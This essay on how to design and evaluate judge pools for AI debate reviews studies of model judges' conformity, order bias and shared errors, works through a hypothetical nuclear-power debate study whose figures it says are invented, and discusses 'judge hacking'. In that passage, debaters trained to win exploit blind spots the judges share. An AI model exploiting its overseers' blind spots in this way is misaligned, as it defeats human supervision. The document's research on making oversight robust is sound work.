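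Agreement between judges with opposite beliefs can also mislead, because it can rise when both defer to the same adviser. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for one statement and, in this study, was wrong half the time. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. By the same arithmetic, agreement between the two kinds of judge roughly doubled, from 17% to 36%, although overall accuracy dropped slightly.

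The figures for models need some caution. The instructions told a judge to answer "authentically" from its assigned belief, but also allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge whose answer fits the false belief may therefore only be following the first instruction, and such judges may agree partly because they are playing the same role. The changes during the debate were also not statistically significant for either belief in this condition, though they went in the same directions in all seven sets of model panels. Other models behaved differently. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

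### Changing one judge on a panel

Carro and colleagues also gave the same debates to two panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges that differed only in one member's belief. When two of the three judges had the true belief, the majority vote after the debate was right 95.5% of the time. When one of those two had the false belief instead, it was right 12.1% of the time. At those rates, the two panels must have disagreed on at least 83% of the debates.

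With seven judges, changing one judge's assigned belief reversed a four-to-three majority and cut accuracy from 91.9% to 20.7%. Larger panels did not significantly improve final accuracy under any rule the researchers tried. Confidence could not be used to identify wrong majorities either, because it followed the assigned belief. Models assigned false beliefs were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

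### Who gives way when models deliberate

In other panels, the models deliberated for three rounds. They shared their main points, replied to one another and then gave a final answer. Depending on the rule, each model answered for itself or the panel had to reach a consensus. A minority judge is one whose answer after the debate differed from the panel's majority.

| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority judges who switched | Majority judges who switched | Agreement in a split panel, before and after (arithmetic) | Accuracy before and after deliberation |
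|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free deliberation | 25.1% | 8.2% | 33% → 48% | 50.5% → 50.0% (per judge) |
| Forced consensus | 53.8% | 5.1% | 33% → 66% | 49.0% → 44.0% (per panel) |

Nearly all the panels were split after the debate, because each contained judges with opposite beliefs. When a panel splits two to one, only one of the three pairs of judges agrees. The later agreement figures assume that judges switch independently. On that assumption, free deliberation raised agreement in split panels by about 15 points without improving accuracy, and forced consensus doubled agreement while accuracy fell.

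Carro and colleagues call this conformity, which here means moving towards the majority for any reason. The models saw one another's arguments and answers, so the switching rates can't show whether a judge was convinced by the arguments or simply followed the majority. If better arguments caused the switching, though, minority judges should have switched more often when they were wrong. Instead, in uniform panels of three, 25.8% of minority judges who held the right answer gave it up, while 17.7% of those who held the wrong answer switched to the right one. The difference was in the same direction in panels of seven (16.5% and 8.6%). Their direct tests of this difference in panels of three were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the safest conclusion is that being right gave a minority judge no visible advantage.

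The rise from 25.1% to 53.8% in the forced-consensus results may partly reflect a change in the question. The last prompt told the models that they should now agree, then asked what the agreement between all the judges had been. A minority judge that correctly reported that the others favoured Statement 1 would count as having switched to Statement 1, even if it still preferred Statement 2.

The drop in accuracy has a similar problem. Of 386 panels, 24 went from a correct majority to an incorrect result, and 5 went from an incorrect majority to a correct result. But about 16 panels (4.1%) failed to agree, and the researchers counted these as incorrect. If most of them had a correct majority before deliberation, the scoring rule would explain most of the drop. The switching rates also imply that all three judges gave the same final answer in at most about 60% of the split panels, so the researchers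 presumably counted many panels as agreeing when one judge still differed.

Even so, no version of this result suggests that requiring consensus improved the verdicts. A study that used this rule would report high agreement because its judges were told to agree.

### Panels of different models

Deliberation helped when the judges were different models. Carro and colleagues built mixed panels using five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gave each judge a persona with a race, religion, gender and other traits. Each judge also had a true or false belief, as before.

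| Panels of seven, accuracy per judge | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models and personas | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| Uniform (Claude Sonnet 4) | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |

The 6-point gain in mixed panels was statistically significant, but the 3-point loss in uniform panels was not. The difference between the two changes was highly significant. In mixed panels of seven, 27.8% of minority judges with false beliefs adopted the right answer, while 11.1% of those with true beliefs abandoned it.

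Variety of viewpoints is only one possible explanation. The mixed panels varied both the model and the persona, so we can't tell which mattered. They also started about 11 points more accurate, because their judges held the false belief less firmly. Moving towards the majority tends to raise accuracy when more than half of the judges are right, but not when the panel is evenly balanced. The same degree of conformity could therefore raise a mixed panel's accuracy without changing a uniform panel's.

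A simple vote might have produced the whole gain. If seven judges were each right 58.3% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 68% of the time, more than the 64.3% that judges on the mixed panels reached by deliberating. The judges' errors were surely not independent, so a real vote would probably have been right less than 68% of the time. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, so it is unclear whether the gain came from deliberation or just from the choice of judges.

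Using models from different companies doesn't ensure that they make different errors. Kohli's nine models were worth about two independent votes when labelling sentences. When Kohli repeated the test on a task closer to debate, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Its majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. In the original labelling task, keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the panel's effective votes to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step, as the debate judges also had to, raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Of the more sophisticated ways to combine the votes, the most successful stable method recovered only about 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost to shared errors. None of these tasks was a debate, but they suggest that the benefit of mixing models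 has to be measured each time.

Carro and colleagues found a shared error in the debates themselves. They presented every debate in both orders, and three small open-weight models favoured whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. If a panel of these models all read each debate in the same order, they will often agree on the side they read first, whether or not it is right. In the group's 2025 study, where the debaters took turns, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker instead.

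## Designing a judge pool for debates without a known answer

The questions in Carro and colleagues' study had known answers, so the researchers could see when judges agreed on a wrong one, which isn't possible for a contested policy question. To learn from agreement on such a question, researchers have to design the study so that they don't mistake the effects of similar judges, shared instructions or contact between judges for the effect of the debate.

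Suppose the question is whether a country should build new nuclear power stations. One AI system argues for building them, another argues against, and 60 people read the transcript, which takes about 15 minutes. (All the results of this study are invented.)

### Whom the judges stand for

The researcher wants to make a claim about adults in the country. In a national survey, 50% of them favoured new power stations, 30% opposed them and 20% were undecided. A random sample of 60 judges would contain about 30 supporters, 18 opponents and 12 undecided people. Stratified sampling means recruiting a set number of judges from each defined group, so the researcher can take 20 from each and weight the results afterwards.

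The researcher groups people by the opinions they give in a short survey that also covers other topics. The survey takes place a week before the debate because people who state an opinion just before reading might feel bound to defend it. It also asks about beliefs that could drive the opinion, such as trust in the nuclear regulator. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* suggests measuring judges' beliefs this way and testing whether debate reduces their influence.

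| Opinion before the debate | Share of adults | Judges | Chose "yes" after the debate | Agreement within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 50% | 20 | 16 | 66% |
| Against | 30% | 20 | 6 | 56% |
| Undecided | 20% | 20 | 11 | 48% |

In total, 33 of the 60 judges chose "yes", or 55%. But supporters make up half the population and only a third of the judges. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 55%, which is 60%. The margin of error is about 11.5 points either way, so the study can't rule out an even split. (A simple random sample of 60 would have a margin of about 12.4 points, so recruiting equal groups has cost no precision.)

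Weighting makes more difference when the recruitment platform's members lean toward one side. If 75% of members favoured nuclear power, 15% opposed it and 10% were undecided, about 70% of an unweighted random sample would choose "yes".

The researcher should also report agreement between supporters and opponents. Before the debate, people in the same group always agreed and people in different groups never did, because the researcher had sorted them by their answers to the same question. After the debate, four supporters and six opponents had changed sides, and pairs with one person from each original group agreed 38% of the time. Agreement across all pairs of the 40 people was 49% both before and after the debate, so reporting only that figure would have hidden the ten changes of mind.

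Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, but it is informative only for a set of debates. It estimates chance agreement from the verdicts themselves, so with a single debate and n judges it always equals −1/(n − 1) unless everyone agrees. For 60 judges, that is about −0.02, whether they split 30 to 30 or 59 to 1.

Groups of 20 are also too small to detect small differences reliably. The study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference is at least about 44 percentage points. It would almost certainly miss a gap of about 10 points, like the one between Rahman and colleagues' mainstream and sceptical judges. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed 200 people, 20 for each combination of procedure and prior belief, to have an 80% chance of finding a medium-sized interaction between the two. With 60 judges, the researcher should keep to two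 or three groups and treat differences between them as descriptive. Dividing the judges by three opinions, two genders, three age bands and four regions would make 72 groups, more than the number of judges.

If a judge pool can be balanced on only one trait, prior belief is usually a better choice than demographics. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed about 89,000 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Groups of the same gender disagreed less than evenly mixed groups, but only by about 2% of the average disagreement, and increasing the spread of ages by one standard deviation raised disagreement by about 1%. In a debate about nuclear power, a pool balanced by age and gender could consist almost entirely of people who favour it. But demographic quotas are still worth having if a trait affects what people have at stake, as living near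 a proposed site would.

### Sealed verdicts and reasons

Each judge reads the transcript alone and submits a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of reasons. The verdict is sealed, so the judge can't change it and nobody else can see it. This prevents the cascades that start when judges see earlier verdicts. A yes-or-no verdict may be enough. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that a two-point scale for scoring proposals was simpler than a three-point one and equally reliable.

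In British Parliamentary debating, the format of the World Universities Debating Championship, judges discuss the round and try to agree on a result. In World Schools debating, each judge completes a ballot before any discussion, and the majority decides. Both are reasonable ways to pick a winner, but only separate ballots show how much the judges agreed independently.

Researchers can use judges' reasons to find a shared error even without an answer key. Suppose 12 of the 33 judges who chose "yes" mention a low construction cost that the debater quoted, and the researcher finds that the figure is for a different type of reactor. Those 12 verdicts all depend on the same mistake in the transcript, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12.

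Judges' confidence is harder to use. In Carro and colleagues' study, the more confident judges were right more often after a debate, but judges also became more confident after a consultancy without becoming more accurate. On a policy question, the researcher can't check whether confidence reflects accuracy, so they should report an unweighted count first and a confidence-weighted one second.

The obvious objection to sealed verdicts is that judges can't correct one another. Someone who notices the wrong construction cost has no way to tell the others. The Delphi method was designed for this situation. Participants answer anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and they answer again, often over several rounds. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, using it for grants removed "group think" and led to more funding for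 innovative ideas. (That is a change in what got funded, and innovative proposals are not always better ones.)

Anonymity removes the pressure to please a senior colleague, but Delphi summaries often include the average or spread of answers. People who see those may converge without becoming more accurate, as in Lorenz and colleagues' estimation experiment. For the nuclear debate, the coordinator can leave out all verdicts and tallies and circulate only points that a judge can check, such as the wrong cost. Merging duplicate points and shuffling the order make it harder to guess which side is ahead. All 60 judges get this list before they give a second verdict.

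### Which instructions to fix and which to vary

Instructions that define the task have to be the same for every judge. In this study, all judges answer the same question, give their own opinion after reading, and don't look anything up during the first round. If half the judges instead decided which side had debated better, the two halves would be answering different questions.

Other instructions could easily have been different, and the researcher should vary them at random. For example, judges might receive one of two reasonable checklists of things to consider. Checklist A starts with emissions and energy security, and Checklist B starts with cost and nuclear waste. Within each belief group, ten judges get A and ten get B.

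With Checklist A, 21 of 30 judges choose "yes", compared with 12 of 30 with Checklist B. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 54. Pairs of judges agree 57% of the time when both use A, 50% when both use B, and 46% when they use different checklists. A researcher who had happened to write only Checklist A would have reported that 70% of judges favoured new power stations, and one who had written only B would have reported 40%. Readers need to know that the weighted figure of 60% is an average over both checklists.

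The same 60 judges can test a second feature, such as which side comes first in the transcript. Half the judges with each checklist, chosen at random, read the "yes" side first and the other half read the "no" side first, which puts 15 people in each of the four combinations. Each comparison still uses all 60 judges, with 30 in each group. If judges tend to favour whichever side they read first, that bias will show up as disagreement between judges who read the sides in different orders.

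A detailed rule would probably reduce the noise in the verdicts, since detailed criteria greatly raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. But the researcher wants to know what adults in the country would conclude, and those adults decide without a rulebook how much weight to give to waste or emissions. One fixed rule would be right for a study of whether judges can apply a government's published energy policy.

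### Several panels on the same debate

Suppose the researcher also wants to know what happens when judges confer. After all 60 judges have given sealed verdicts, the researcher gives them the list of checkable points and both checklists, so that panels don't differ in their instructions. Then 36 of the judges form six panels of six, each with two supporters, two opponents and two undecided people, while the other 24 reread the transcript alone. Everyone then votes again in private.

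| The 36 judges who confer | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "yes" | 20 | 24 |
| Agreement within panels | 44% | 100% |
| Agreement between judges on different panels | 50% | 47% |

Four panels end up unanimous for "yes" and two for "no". The outcome depends on which panel a judge joins, as it did for the grant panels in Pier and colleagues' study.

Fourteen of the 36 panel judges switched sides between their first and second verdicts, nine to "yes" and five to "no". Of the 24 judges who reread the transcript alone, three switched. The researcher needed this second group to show that most of the switching on the panels came from the discussion, rather than from a second look or the list of checkable points.

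Six is about the smallest useful number of panels, because with fewer, even complete agreement could easily be luck. If every panel decided by tossing a coin, five panels would all reach the same verdict 6% of the time, and six panels would do so 3% of the time.

Private final votes matter here too. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that a panel's single consensus score doesn't show how far its members agreed.

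Hesselberg and colleagues think that sending the same applications to several independent panels would be the most direct test of a panel's reliability, but funders usually find it too expensive and impractical, though some have tried it. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* lists using two independent panels among 50 changes to grant review, and associates it with higher agreement on funding decisions and less attention to applicants' track records. Adding a second panel lets funders measure agreement but doesn't obviously raise it, so the improvement may have come from the change in what reviewers looked at.

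Duplicate panels are much cheaper for debates than for grant applications, because a debate judge needs about 15 minutes for a transcript, while a grant reviewer may need hours for each application. Liu and colleagues paid people $4.50 for roughly that much time. At their rate, the first verdicts of 60 judges cost $270 and the second round costs about the same, before platform fees and the coordinators' time.

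### How many judges

For $540 the researcher could instead have had one judge for each of 120 different debates. This design is better for measuring average accuracy on questions with known answers, because verdicts on different debates are less correlated than verdicts on the same one, but it can't measure agreement. A compromise is to have two judges for each of 60 debates, which is enough to estimate average agreement, and to save large panels for the few questions where the researcher expects judges to disagree.

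The Spearman-Brown formula, which gave the reliability of a panel's average from the reliability of a single reviewer, can also run in reverse. If a single judge's scores have reliability r, the number of separate judges needed for an average with reliability R is

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Researchers often call a reliability of 0.75 good. For that target, the formula gives 3(1 − r)/r judges, where r is the reliability of a single judge. If r is 0.20, the pool needs twelve judges.

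Hesselberg and colleagues made this calculation for four funders, whose reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7. They started with 134,991 reviews from 2013 to 2024 and kept those with complete data and at least one comparable review of the same application.

| Funder | Reviewers | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 110 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
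| Kavli Trust | 12 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3,803 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 49 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

(The paper also gives 15 for the Foundation Dam, but the rounded reliability of 0.18 implies 14.) The funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per application. Hesselberg and colleagues consider 8 to 15 reviews per application far beyond what most funders can manage, but a debate study could easily collect that many judgments per debate.

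The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability even though its reviewers' scores were the closest together, at an average of 0.54 points from the mean. Its applications also received very similar scores, so there was little difference between them for reviewers to agree about. To find r for the nuclear study, the researcher needs a pilot with several debates, say 20 policy debates with five judges each, because r depends on how much the debates differ from one another. If all 20 are close contests, r will likewise be low, and the formula will give a higher number of judges than it would for a more varied set of debates.

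If the pilot gives r = 0.20, the average score from 60 judges has a reliability of 0.94, and the average from each belief group of 20 has a reliability of 0.83, assuming that r is the same within the groups. So 60 judges are more than enough for a stable average across the whole pool, but the researcher needs that many to compare groups, checklists and panels.

These must be 60 different people. At the Kavli Trust, twelve reviewers wrote all 1,332 reviews, about 111 each, and their scores were an average of 1.00 point from the mean, compared with 0.54 to 0.66 at the other funders. When Hesselberg and colleagues left out the Kavli Trust, the share of the variation in disagreement that lay between funders fell from 17.0% to 0.5%, so those twelve people accounted for nearly all of the apparent difference between funders. A debate study that uses the same twelve judges for a hundred debates will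 have 1,200 verdicts, but it may mostly measure the habits of those twelve.

Removing unusually harsh or lenient judges would not reduce disagreement much. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score for its reviewer's general severity, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. They expect clearer criteria and structured forms to help more, but only modestly. In a policy debate, however, clearer criteria may decide the answer in advance.

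A more serious limitation is that the formula treats everything judges have in common as a sign of reliability. In the earlier example of two camps of judges, a mixed pool had a kappa of 0.20 and a pool from one camp had 0.80. With these values for r, the formula gives twelve judges for the mixed pool and only one for the single-camp pool, even though judges from the same camp are more likely to share a mistake.

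The formula for effective votes treats overlap in the opposite way, because it counts only shared errors. A high correlation between judges is good if they share good evidence and bad if they share mistakes, but we can't tell which from their verdicts when the question has no known answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and used a third of the computation. Choosing models that make different mistakes might have worked better, but that requires knowing which items each one gets wrong.

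### Weaknesses that every group of judges shares

Supporters, opponents and undecided people may all share a blind spot, and a debater trained to win could learn to exploit it. Researchers call this judge hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has become the main source of proposals for dealing with it.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda treats human supervision of AI as a problem of designing a process for combining judgments. It asks whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident ratings, pooled several people's ratings, or let people discuss an output before rating it. On discussion, it cites Navajas and colleagues' result from Buenos Aires. The agenda leaves these questions to other researchers, and The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, has offered to pay for the work.

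The agenda assumes that each AI output has a true quality that someone could in theory find out. That may hold for parts of the nuclear debate, such as what a power station will cost. It is less clear that there is a true answer to how much a small risk of an accident should count against lower emissions. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment and contested values as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Pooling verdicts may bring them closer to the truth if judges disagree because of bias, but if they disagree about values, the average is only a summary of what they want. That is a good reason to publish each group's result next to the weighted one.

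In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Asking a question enough times corrects for random errors. But if people are reliably wrong about a question, asking it again gives the same wrong answer, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

His proposal changes the rules of the debate and leaves the judges as they are. Suppose human judges are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but we don't know which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to 1% of the total. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only if she has an argument that holds up whichever 1% of answers is wrong.

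Judges who are wrong on 1% of the questions people normally face might be wrong far more often in a debate, because debaters choose which questions come up. If people tend to misjudge comparisons between very small probabilities, a skilled debater could turn a whole argument about nuclear safety into such comparisons, and the judges might then be wrong most of the time.

A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure the error rate when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply suggested comparing ordinary judges with teams that have more expertise and time, which can sometimes give more accurate answers. Failing that, developers could raise the assumed error rate until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This would find about the highest rate at which debates are still useful, but it wouldn't show that the rate is high enough to be safe.

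Voudouris (2026) proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people oversee each debate, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk he gave while at UK AISI. He argues that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify errors when jurors share a bias. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata gives a theoretical argument for juries and leaves four questions open: how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse juries should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI models.

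Carro and colleagues offer their results on voting, deliberation and mixed panels as first evidence on all four, but they note that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the study measured how juries do on average. Voudouris, Witte and Akata care more about the worst case, in which debaters pick whatever claims the jury is most likely to get wrong.

The nuclear study has the same limitation because its debaters also argue fixed positions. The researcher can partly compensate with two additions. The first is to have the same 60 judges read a few debates on factual energy questions with known answers, argued by debaters who have been rewarded for winning. The researcher can then measure how often judges from all three groups make the same mistake. The result applies to the policy debate only if the debaters there exploit similar weaknesses in the judges.

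The other addition, based on the reply to Irving's post, is to have a dozen energy specialists judge the same transcript, with a full day and access to sources instead of 15 minutes. If ten of them reject a safety argument that most of the 60 judges accepted, that argument is worth examining more closely. However, the specialists may well disagree with each other. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviews by subject experts to agree more than reviews by general panel members, but disagreement among the experts was about 15% higher.
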